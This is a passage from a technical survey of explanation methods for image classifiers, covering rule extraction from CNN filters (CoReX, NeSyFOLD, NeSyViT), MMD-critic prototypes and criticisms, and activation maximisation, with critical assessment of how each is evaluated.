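Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four pairs of classes: the correct and scrambled Picasso faces; women and men in Adience, which contains everyday face photographs labelled by gender; the teapots and vases from ImageNet; and cancerous and healthy colon tissue in PathMNIST, whose microscope images are only 28 pixels wide. They used VGG16 for the first three pairs and ResNet50 for the tissue. The fidelity of the rules ranged from 0.986 to 1.000.

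They measured fidelity on the same images from which Aleph had learned the rules. The teapot score of 0.997, for example, is 330 out of the 331 images Aleph learned from. This is also true for the "test" data, because although the network had not seen those images during training, Aleph learned a new set of rules from them, and the fidelity score applies to the new rules. The scores therefore measure how well the rules fit the network's answers for the images they were learned from, not how well they predict its answers for other images. Rabold and colleagues had set a harder test, learning rules from 100 images and checking them on 1,998.

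A close fit is easy to get here. For the teapots and vases, 498 of the 512 filters appear in the background knowledge, which gives almost 250,000 ordered pairs of filters for each spatial relation. With only 331 images, some conditions will match the labels by chance.

The facts are also partly circular. LRP conserves relevance, so the relevances of all the filters add up, at least roughly, to the network's score. A list of the filters with large positive or negative relevance therefore reveals much of the network's answer, and rules that predict the answer from such a list have an advantage over rules about the image alone. The concept detectors for the Picasso faces used only activations, which do not include the weights that later layers give them.

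For the Picasso images, Aleph had described VGG16's behaviour in a single rule using three human concepts. With VGG16's own filters, it needed rules containing 44 different filters, and no rule covered more than 44 of the 257 images that the network labelled as faces. On the test images, the rules contained 31 filters, and the three rules with the widest coverage used different pairs of filters from the top three on the training images. The network was the same both times, so the rules should have changed much less if they described what led it to label an image as a face.

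### Masking the filters in the rules

To find out whether the network depends on the filters in the rules, Finzel and colleagues set the outputs of selected filters to zero, which they call masking, and ran the network again. They first masked the filters that had never passed the relevance threshold. Then they masked those and the filters in the rules together. They scored the network by F1, which combines precision (the share of images labelled "face" that are faces) and recall (the share of faces labelled "face"):

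$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Images | Fidelity of rules | Filters in rules | F1, irrelevant filters masked | F1, rule filters masked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 0.986 | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso, test | 0.998 | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Adience, training (rules for "female") | 1.000 | 10 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
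| Adience, test (rules for "female") | 0.998 | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots, training | 0.997 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PathMNIST, training | 1.000 | 6 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| PathMNIST, test | 0.998 | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The Picasso network clearly depends on the 44 filters as a group, but it is harder to say how masking them damages it. On the test images, half of which are faces, the masked network's F1 of 0.669 is almost exactly what it would get by labelling every image a face, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 of 0.299 on the training images probably means the reverse, that it missed most of the faces. Masking may have raised all the network's output scores on the test images and lowered them on the training images, instead of removing its ability to recognise how faces are arranged.

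Finzel and colleagues also did not test the effect of masking 44 filters that were relevant but absent from the rules. They used filters with little relevance for comparison, and masking those would do little harm under any theory. If masking the relevant filters outside the rules had done just as much damage, the experiment would support the relevance threshold and not the rules.

The teapot result counts against the rules more directly. The network separated teapots from vases perfectly without the ten filters that the rules mention, so the rules leave out evidence that was enough to classify every image correctly. The network may still have used those ten filters when they were available, since other filters may carry the same information and compensate when they are missing. The same is true of the tissue images in the PathMNIST test set, where masking seven more filters changed nothing.

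Finzel and colleagues also conclude that the spatial arrangement of concepts contributes to the network's performance. Masking can't establish that, because it removes concepts without rearranging them.

### A second rule learner

Finzel and colleagues repeated the experiments with Popper, a newer ILP system. Aleph builds rules one at a time from a chosen example, whereas Popper generates a candidate rule, tests it on all the examples, and uses the failures to narrow the search. For instance, if a rule covers no positive example, adding conditions cannot help, so Popper excludes every longer version. When several rules each cover some positive examples and no negative ones, a solver looks for a combination that covers all the positives.

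Popper handles noise with the minimum description length principle, which trades the length of the rules against their errors. In a simplified version, a rule set's score is its number of conditions plus the number of examples it gets wrong, and lower is better. A set with three conditions and two errors scores 5, so it is preferred to one with twelve conditions and no errors, which scores 12. Aleph, as Finzel and colleagues used it, is more likely than Popper to add a rule for an odd example or store the example itself. They regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because the resulting rules show the user where the network relies on something strange. There is a good argument for this view, since the network's odd answers are part of the behaviour that needs explaining.

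They gave Popper thirty minutes for each experiment and tried two ways of guiding the search. In setting A, Popper had to find concepts before it could relate them, and in setting B it started from the relations. For the teapots, the three searches ended as follows:

| System | Filters in rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Popper, setting A | 3 | 1.000 |
| Aleph | 10 | 0.997 |
| Popper, setting B | 370 | 1.000 |

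All three cases used the same network and images, so we cannot tell from fidelity whether the network's reasons involve three filters or 370. Handles, spouts and lids appear in the rules of both systems, which Finzel and colleagues take as a hint that the method is robust. The agreement about these parts is encouraging, but the size of the explanation depended almost entirely on the search.

Popper did noticeably worse on the Picasso faces, with a fidelity between 0.846 and 0.890. This was the only dataset where the researchers knew that the right answer depended on spatial relations.

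### Grouping images by the rules that cover them

Finzel and colleagues also use the rules to group images, putting two images in the same group if exactly the same rules cover both. Two rules give four possible groups: images covered by both rules, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. A large group shows a common pattern in the network's answers, and a small one may contain unusual cases.

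In the Adience test images, the largest group of faces labelled "female" mostly had "eyes above a smiling mouth" in common. Eyes are above the mouth in any upright face, so the relation adds no information and the rule amounts to "is smiling". That is useful to know about a gender classifier, but a heatmap of the smiling mouth would have raised the same suspicion.

In one small group, every image had a filter whose relevance lay on an artefact at the border of the photograph. Finzel and colleagues then prevented Aleph from using that filter. Aleph found new rules that covered all the same images except one outlier with the artefact, and fidelity was otherwise unchanged. They present this as a way of revising the explanation to fit expert knowledge. However, the constraint changed only the surrogate, so a user who removed the artefact from the rules would get an explanation that omitted it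 even though the network still responded to it. To change the network, the user would have to retrain it or mask the filter, which affects every input.

No rule covered one of the images, so it belonged to no group. It showed a man whom the network had labelled as female. Finzel and colleagues suggest that gaps like this can reveal abnormal behaviour, but they are a weak way of finding mistakes. The network labelled 36 of the 200 men in this test as female. The fidelity of 0.9975 means that the rules disagreed with the network on one image out of 400, so they must also classify the other 35 men as female, leaving no gap to reveal those mistakes.

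The rules may also fail to cover an image because the pipeline left a concept out of the background knowledge. They missed one teapot that the network had labelled correctly. The spout filter's relevance was below the threshold in that image, so the background knowledge contained no spout for the best rule to match.

### Four birders

Finzel and colleagues also asked people with birding experience whether the explanations were useful. They trained networks to separate one pair of similar sparrow species (Brewer's and vesper) from another (fox and song), and did the same for four species of blackbird. Four raters then ranked a heatmap, a rule in words, the two combined, and an official description of the species by how well each helped them tell the birds apart.

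The combined explanations and the official descriptions ranked above heatmaps or rules alone. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.70 for the sparrows and 0.18 for the blackbirds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers use a scale that counts anything below 0.67 as low, so the blackbird rankings are very weak evidence, and four raters is a small sample regardless of agreement.

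A larger study of the same design would still not show whether the explanations describe what the network relies on. The raters judged whether an explanation picked out features that matter for identifying the bird, so the official descriptions did well even though they contain no information about the network. An explanation could pick out those features perfectly while the network relied on something else, such as the branch the bird was sitting on.

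### Rules in place of the last layers

Another group of methods also learns rules from filters, but without using relevance or positions. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) recorded each filter as on or off for each image and approximated the behaviour of several layers with a logic program. They found that some filters responded strongly to sets of similar images, which split a class into subclasses.

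NeSyFOLD applies the idea to the last convolutional layer. For every training image, Padalkar and colleagues reduce a filter's map of activations to one number, its overall size, and compare that number with a threshold for the filter:

$$\theta_k = 0.6 \times \text{mean} + 0.7 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

If a filter's numbers have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 over the training images, the threshold is 8.8. Images with 9 and 30 both count as "on", and an image with 8 counts as "off". The result is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each image and a column for each filter.

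An algorithm called FOLD-SE-M turns the table into rules with exceptions, of the kind "X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin". It learns a general rule first. If the rule wrongly covers some negative examples, it swaps the positive and negative examples and learns a rule for the exceptions. A rule for scenes might read

```
target(X, bathroom) :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

where `ab1` stands for an exception that another rule defines. Padalkar and colleagues automated the naming. They take the ten images in which a filter is most active and check which objects it overlaps, using photographs in which people have labelled every pixel. A filter that overlaps several objects about equally gets a compound name, such as "cabinets1_door1".

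The rules then replace all the layers above the filters, so the filters and rules together form a working classifier as well as an explanation. Padalkar and colleagues tested this classifier on photographs of rooms and German traffic signs, using test images that were not used to learn the rules. They also retrained each network with a method that concentrates each class in a few filters. The last three columns of the table give fidelity, accuracy and the total number of conditions in the rules.

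| Task | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 0.97 | 0.89, 0.89, 52 | 0.93, 0.92, 28 | 0.93, 0.92, 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 0.94 | 0.82, 0.81, 118 | 0.85, 0.84, 49 | 0.87, 0.86, 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.65, 0.63, 171 | 0.67, 0.64, 131 | 0.70, 0.67, 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.70 | 0.39, 0.36, 208 | 0.46, 0.42, 131 | 0.49, 0.44, 65 |
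| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.73, 0.73, 626 | 0.75, 0.75, 418 | 0.85, 0.85, 99 |

These scores are lower than CoReX's 0.99, but they are much better evidence because they measure prediction on new images. They also show that agreement between on-or-off rules and the network falls quickly as classes are added. With ten kinds of room, the rules disagree with the network more often than they agree. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when each filter is reduced to a zero or a one. The shortest rule sets come from the retrained networks, so they explain a different network from the one the user set out to explain.

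*Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes a follow-up method, NeSyFOLD-G, which handles filters that duplicate each other. It groups filters with similar activation maps, then learns its rules from the groups. Masking whole groups might also help with the teapot result, where other filters may have compensated for the masked ones.

### Vision transformers

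CoReX and NeSyFOLD depend on filters, and many newer image classifiers have none in the relevant layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in each layer. It usually bases its answer on an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) applied its concept-finding method, which locates object parts well in convolutional networks, to a transformer. The concepts it found reproduced the network's internal values accurately, but their maps spread over the image instead of marking particular parts, and a rule such as "the spout is right of the handle" needs a definite location for each part.

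*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) avoids the problem by giving up positions and changing the network. Its system, NeSyViT, replaces the transformer's final layer with 128 new neurons that take their input from the class token. Training pushes each neuron towards 0 or 1, keeps most of them at 0, and pulls images of the same class towards the same pattern of activations. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from these patterns.

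NeSyViT's rules are accurate and short. With 14 conditions, it correctly classified 94% of test images showing ten kinds of room, compared with 76% for an ordinary vision transformer. On the 43 traffic signs, it reached 98% with 51 conditions, compared with 99% for the ordinary transformer. Averaged over seven tasks, NeSyViT was about five points more accurate than the ordinary transformer, whereas NeSyFOLD's rules were about ten points less accurate than the original convolutional networks.

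NeSyViT is a new classifier whose last step is readable, so its accuracy is not evidence that the rules explain the ordinary transformer. Padalkar and Gupta do not report the rules' fidelity to that transformer, and two classifiers that score 94% and 76% on the same images must disagree on at least 18% of them.

That last step may not explain much either. For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, the program has three rules, which the system tries in order. An image is a bedroom if the "bed" neuron is on. Otherwise it is a bathroom if a neuron labelled "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is off, and otherwise it is a kitchen if a neuron labelled "refrigerator" is on. Padalkar and Gupta admit that some of these labels are misleading. The first neuron does respond consistently to beds, but the other two respond to mixtures of features. The traffic-sign program has 43 rules for 43 classes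 and uses about 44 neurons. With roughly one neuron for each class, a rule is close to "an image belongs to this class if the neuron for this class is on". The rules do not describe the twelve transformer layers underneath, which do the work of recognising the sign.

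## Typical and atypical examples chosen from the data

Rules can only describe features that somebody has named. Prototypes can explain a class without a list of concepts, because they show what its members look like. For example, a person can see the handles and spouts in a few well-chosen photographs of teapots. An algorithm can synthesise prototypes, or a network can learn them during training, but the simplest prototypes are real examples from the data.

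People over-generalise from typical examples. Somebody who has seen only colour portraits of a spaniel may not expect one in a costume. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) therefore adds criticisms, which are real examples that the prototypes represent badly. The paper's algorithm, MMD-critic, selects both prototypes and criticisms, and the user chooses how many of each.

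### Kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

To choose typical examples, the algorithm needs a measure of how similar two examples are. A kernel is a function $k(a,b)$ that provides one. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(a,b) = e^{-\gamma \lVert a-b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly it falls.

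Every kernel corresponds to a way of turning examples into vectors, so that $k(a,b)$ is the inner product of the vectors for $a$ and $b$. The average of these vectors over a set of examples is the set's mean embedding. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets is the distance between their mean embeddings. Nobody has to calculate the vectors, because the squared distance can be written with the kernel alone. For a dataset of $n$ examples and a set $S$ of prototypes chosen from it,

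$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity within the data, which is the same whatever the prototypes are. Making the MMD as small as possible therefore means making the following score as large as possible:

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

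The first part is high when the prototypes resemble many examples in the data. The second part subtracts the prototypes' resemblance to each other, so two near-copies of the same typical example make a poor pair.

### Ten points at three places

Suppose that of ten points, four lie at A, four at B and two at C. Two points have similarity 1 if they are at the same place and 0 otherwise. If the prototypes are one point at A and one at B, each has similarity 1 to four of the ten points, counting itself. The total is 8, and multiplying by 2/(10 × 2) gives 0.8. Between the two prototypes, each has similarity 1 only to itself, so the second part is 2/4 = 0.5. Subtracting this from 0.8 gives a score of 0.3.

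| Prototypes | Resemblance to the data | Resemblance to each other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| two points at A | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

We can try every pair when there are only ten points, but there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten images from 1,000, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search. It adds one prototype at a time, always the one that gives the highest score together with those already chosen. In the ten-point example, it would begin with a point at A or B, which scores −0.2 on its own, compared with −0.6 for a point at C. The best second choice is a point at the other large group.

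A classic theorem guarantees that a greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score meets certain conditions. It must be 0 for the empty set and must never fall when the set grows. It must also be submodular, which means that an extra prototype adds less to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Szabó (2017), in a lecture on the paper, sets out what the kernel has to be like for the proof to work. Among other things, the similarity between two different examples can be at most

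$$\frac{1}{n^3 + 2n^2 - 2n - 3}$$

of an example's similarity to itself. For ten points that is 1/1,177, and for 1,000 images it is about one in a billion. The ten points above don't come close, since different points at the same place have similarity 1.

A Gaussian kernel meets the condition if $\gamma$ is large enough, but then each image counts as similar only to itself, and all sets of the same size get almost the same score. The guarantee therefore applies only where the choice of prototypes hardly matters. Even there, the first step breaks one of the conditions, because a single prototype scores about $2/n - 1$, which is below the empty set's 0 whenever there are more than two examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls the objective only "approximately submodular". Greedy search may still work well in practice, as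 it does for the ten points, but experiments are needed to show that.

### The witness function

Once it has the prototypes, MMD-critic looks for the places where they differ most from the data. It uses the witness function, which is an example's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j)$$

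With prototypes at A and B, the function is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 at both and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 at C. The prototypes slightly over-represent A and B and leave out C, so a point at C is the criticism.

The idea came from statistics. *Statistical Model Criticism Using Kernel Two Sample Tests* used the witness function to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its training data. MMD-critic replaces the statistical model with the set of prototypes, so the "criticism" is of the prototypes and does not involve a classifier.

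To avoid choosing several similar criticisms, the algorithm adds a term to the sum of the absolute values of $f$. The term is the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix. For two criticisms with similarity $s$, it equals $\log(1 - s^2)$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and falls without limit as they become identical, so MMD-critic would never choose both points at C.

Because the algorithm ignores the sign of $f$, a criticism can also be an example that the prototypes over-represent. Suppose the user asks for three prototypes, and the search adds one at C. Then $f$ is 0.07 at A and B and −0.13 at C. The remaining point at C is still the first criticism, but now because C makes up a third of the prototypes and only a fifth of the data. With five prototypes (two at A, two at B and one at C), the proportions match exactly and no example stands out, so whether an example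 counts as atypical depends partly on how many prototypes the user requests.

### Digits, dogs and four people

Kim and colleagues first tested the prototypes on the USPS collection of handwritten digits. They gave each test image the label of its nearest prototype and counted the errors. MMD-critic did as well as or better than two earlier ways of choosing prototypes, and its error fell especially fast with the first few prototypes. The researchers compared images by their raw pixels, using either an ordinary Gaussian kernel or a "local" one that sets the similarity between images with different labels to zero. The ordinary kernel did slightly better. The experiment didn't test the criticisms, which the researchers instead judged by eye. They found that the criticisms captured outliers, digits written in unusual ways.

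They then ran MMD-critic on photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, describing each photograph by 2,048 numbers from an existing image network. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

The third experiment tested whether the examples help people. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new image to assign to one of them. Participants saw the groups as a raw collection with 100 images per species, a random sample, prototypes, or prototypes with criticisms. The last three conditions used the same number of images. Each of the four participants, all men, answered 21 questions, including three for practice.

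| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |
| Prototypes | 75% | 1.04 |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |

The study is far too small to establish that criticisms help. The participants gave 72 answers that counted, so if each condition had about a quarter of them, the gap between 75% and 87.5% is about two answers. Kim and colleagues call the study a pilot, and their slides list three participants. When Jitkrittum (2017) presented the paper to a journal club, one of his questions was about the number of participants.

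In the reviews that the NIPS conference (2016) published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that people might have done just as well with criticisms chosen at random. Another objected that the paper compared MMD-critic only with methods for choosing prototypes, not with methods for finding outliers. In principle, MMD-critic differs from outlier detection because it should pick members of neglected groups before isolated examples. Among $n$ examples, one that resembles no other has a witness value of $1/n$, while each member of a tight group of 20 that no prototype represents has a value of about $20/n$. The study did not test whether this difference makes the criticisms more useful.

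### Where a trained model comes in

Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. In the study, however, participants predicted each animal's true group. No classifier had labelled the images, so the results concern how well people understood the data. One of the NIPS reviewers missed this distinction and described the paper as presenting a way to find examples on which a model performs badly. In 2018, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo themselves, writing with Ghosh, said that the approach "has not been extended for explaining a model".

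One way to make the selection depend on a classifier is to group the examples by the labels it gives them. *This part looks alike this* (2025) defines a prototype as having the classifier's label rather than the true one. If a model labels a lighthouse as a ship, the "ship" prototypes then have to represent the lighthouse too, and it may be chosen as a criticism, which would help somebody checking the model. But two models that give the same labels would get the same prototypes, even if they arrived at those labels in different ways.

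The other way is to compare examples by the activations they produce in the model. Two photographs count as similar if the network represents them similarly, so a different network can give different prototypes. Xplique, a software library for explaining neural networks, lets the user run MMD-critic on the activations of a chosen layer. *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic similarly, to pick images that illustrate the concepts inside a trained convolutional network. If the chosen layer records the colour of the background, the prototypes may represent different backgrounds even when the later layers ignore that colour.

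Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, tie similarity more closely to what the model has learned. For each example, they calculate how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would affect its fit to that example. The results form a vector $f_i$, and the similarity of two examples is

$$\kappa(x_i,x_j) = f_i^{\top}\, \mathcal{I}^{-1} f_j$$

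where the matrix $\mathcal{I}$ puts the weights on a common scale. Two examples are similar if changing the weights would affect the model's fit to both in the same way. Khanna and colleagues replaced MMD-critic's greedy search with a related one that also gives each chosen example a weight.

They used this to look for training images that mislead a network. The network correctly classified 99.22% of the test images of handwritten digits. They selected the 300 training images most responsible for its mistakes on 4s and 9s, removed some of them, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose as they removed up to 200, then fell when they removed all 300. Removing images at random generally lowered accuracy.

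This is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking set of prototypes, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect on the model. However, they used the network's mistakes on the test set to choose the images and then measured the improvement on the same test set, which favours their selection over a random one. A second experiment avoids this problem. They flipped the labels of 20% of the emails in a spam dataset, apart from 500 that they kept clean, and used mistakes on the clean emails to find the wrong labels. Their method found more of the wrong labels than an earlier method based on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. Neither method used the test emails.

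Even a prototype chosen by similarity in the model's activations doesn't show which of its features the model relied on. If MMD-critic grouped photographs by the activations of the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, it might well return a tagged photograph as the prototype for "horse". But the photograph would also show a horse, and most people would look at the horse rather than the tag.

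### Choosing the kernel and the number of prototypes

The choice of kernel can completely change the result. With raw pixels, a digit and the same digit shifted a few pixels to the right may count as quite different, while with network activations they may be nearly identical. If the constant $\gamma$ is very large, each example resembles only itself, and if it is very small, all examples resemble each other about equally. In both cases, almost any set of prototypes is as good as any other. Kim and colleagues left the effect of the kernel and the choice of the number of prototypes to future work.

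A Gaussian kernel gives a similarity near zero whether two examples are fairly far apart or extremely far apart, so MMD hardly distinguishes the two cases. *SPOT* instead selects prototypes by optimal transport, which measures how far the weight on the prototypes would have to move to match the data.

Weighting the prototypes is one way to make the result less sensitive to their number. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy and colleagues, 2017) does this and treats the prototypes with the lowest weights as the criticisms. For the ten points, one prototype at each place, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, reproduces the data exactly, and C is again the criticism because it has the lowest weight. *UniPROT* instead requires equal weights, which improved the representation of small classes in its tests.

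Another approach penalizes each prototype. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an objective that adds up the examples that no prototype of their own class covers, the examples that prototypes of other classes cover, and the number of prototypes multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which the user still has to choose. If the ten points all belong to one class, a third prototype at C covers two more of them, so it is worth adding only if $\lambda$ is below 2.

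### Prototypes for a random forest

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, apply these ideas to random forests, which consist of many decision trees that vote on the answer. They count two examples as similar if they end up in the same leaf, or final branch, in many of the trees. They choose prototypes so that every training example is close to one of them. To test the prototypes, they build a surrogate model that gives each held-out example the label of its nearest prototype, and they measure its fidelity to the forest.

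Karolczak and Stefanowski also try to show which features of a prototype matter. They apply SHAP, a local explanation method that divides a prediction among the input features, to an example and to its nearest prototype. They then multiply the two scores for each feature and highlight the features with the highest products, which they call "alike parts". For one apple in a fruit-quality dataset, the alike parts were size, sweetness and ripeness, out of seven features.

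Finally, they add the same products to the objective for choosing prototypes, hoping to make the prototypes' important features more varied. The table shows fidelity with and without this addition for two selection algorithms. G-KM picks the same number of prototypes for every class, and SM-A picks whichever prototype improves the objective most, regardless of class. The second column gives the best of three simple surrogates: naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree.

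| Data | Best simple surrogate | G-KM | G-KM with SHAP | SM-A | SM-A with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 0.833 | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.787 | 0.611 |
| Rain in Australia | 0.932 | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.893 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.947 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.851 |
| Diabetes | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.948 |
| Airline passengers | 0.913 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.856 |
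| Wine quality | 0.705 | 0.798 | 0.867 | 0.769 | 0.786 |

G-KM's prototypes beat the simple surrogates on all six datasets, so a surrogate can predict the forest's answers well using a small set of examples. But to find the nearest prototype, the surrogate must run the new example through the forest's trees, so it still relies heavily on the forest. Karolczak and Stefanowski also report scores for the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test data, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

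The SHAP addition has mixed results. It lowers fidelity on four of the six datasets with SM-A and on one with G-KM. It also has more settings to tune, so choosing them on the test data helps it more. The formula is odd because the products add to an objective that the algorithm minimises. It therefore penalises prototypes for sharing important features with the examples they represent, although those are the features the method highlights for the user.

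The highlighting does not depend on that addition, and MMD-critic does not provide it. A user who sees a prototype apple with its ripeness marked knows where to look, provided that SHAP has identified the right features. Karolczak and Stefanowski have not yet tested whether this helps people understand the forest. An explanation can be short and easy to read without being correct. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), a framework for evaluating prototype explanations, scores correctness separately from compactness, which depends on the number of prototypes.

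## Class images synthesised from the network

Activation maximisation constructs a new image that gets a high score for the class, whereas prototypes selected from data are limited to images already collected. Because the constructed image is derived from the network's weights, it should reflect the model more and the data less than a selected prototype does.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. For each class $c$, they searched for the image $x$ that maximises

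$$f_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for the class, $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily large pixel values count against the image. The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

1. Start with a blank image or random noise.
2. Calculate how much a small increase in each pixel would change the penalised score. The list of these numbers is the gradient.
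3. Change each pixel by its entry in the gradient times a small step size $\eta$.
4. Return to step 2 until the penalised score stops rising.

The procedure finds a local maximum, which is better than everything close to it but may not be the best overall. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) adds that the user must choose the step size and when to stop.

Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so an image can raise the probability of "ship" just by lowering the scores of the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score to avoid this, and found that maximising the probability gave less striking images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also favours raw scores, but suggests that the reason may be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

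### Two features and three prototypes

Suppose an input has only two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the score is $x_1 + x_2$, the search maximises

$$x_1 + x_2 - 0.5\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

and the gradient is $(1 - x_1,\ 1 - x_2)$. It is zero only at (1, 1), so the search ends there wherever it starts. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 it would end at (2, 2), so the strength of the features in a prototype depends on the penalty as well as the network.

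Now suppose the score is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, so either feature is enough by itself. While $x_1$ is larger, $x_2$ increases the penalty without raising the score, so the search removes it. The table uses a step size of 0.5.

| Score | Start | After one step | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.55) | (1, 1) |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.05) | (1, 0) |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.05, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

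Suppose the class is "grocery store", $x_1$ is a shop front seen from the car park, and $x_2$ is rows of fruit inside. If no photograph shows both, at least one feature is zero in each photograph, and the two networks give it the same score. Yet the first network's prototype combines both features, while the second network's prototype shows only one of its two decision strategies. The prototypes reveal a real difference between the networks, but it affects only inputs that never occur.

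Simonyan and colleagues saw this kind of mixture in their own results, where a single image combined different aspects of a class's appearance.

### Why the images look like noise

Unless something keeps the image natural, the search usually produces fine-grained noise that the network scores very highly. Part of the reason is that an image contains so many values. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528. If changing one value by 0.01 raises the score by only 0.001, changing all of them in the right directions can raise it by about 150 if the effects add up, although a person would see only faint static. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, exploit the same sensitivity.

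*Feature Visualization* also attributes the noise to layers that shrink the image by skipping or merging positions, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but it says that nobody fully understands the noise.

The penalty on pixel values does little to make the images look natural. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) reports that it leads to mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. Researchers therefore add a prior, an assumption about what natural images look like. One common prior penalises total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, so the penalty discourages rapid alternation more than a single clean edge. Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image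 at random before each step, which discourages patterns that work only in one exact position.

These methods are still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the plain search often gives high-frequency artefacts and uses random transformations to reduce them. *SALVE* (2025) combines the transformations with penalties on pixel values and total variation. It applies both to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list.

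A newer method, MACO, treats the image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at a level typical of natural images and lets the search change only the waves' positions, so fine noise cannot grow stronger. This does not guarantee a natural-looking image, because waves of natural strength in random positions make a cloudy texture that resembles no photograph. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to draw the features behind a prediction, therefore overstates the method's effect when it says that MACO ensures the image stays within the distribution of natural images.

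### Letting a generator draw the image

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, learned the prior from data. They took a generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers called a code into a realistic picture, and searched for the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_y \; f_c(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

where $G(y)$ is the picture that the generator draws from code $y$. The search can reach only pictures that the generator can draw, and the results looked far more like photographs than earlier ones.

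But the realism might come from the generator, so they trained three more networks on 2,000 classes each. Half the classes contained ordinary photographs. The other half contained altered ones, which were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first network, recoloured for the second and blurred for the third. The same generator produced cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurred images for the altered classes, so it does not impose normal shapes and colours on everything. It could still make subtler additions. If a network recognised table lamps by the shade alone, the generator might still draw the base, because lamps in photographs have one.

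Montavon and colleagues explain the risk with a version of the objective that uses probabilities. It adds the logarithm of $p(x)$, a separate model's estimate of how likely the image is, to the logarithm of the network's probability for the class:

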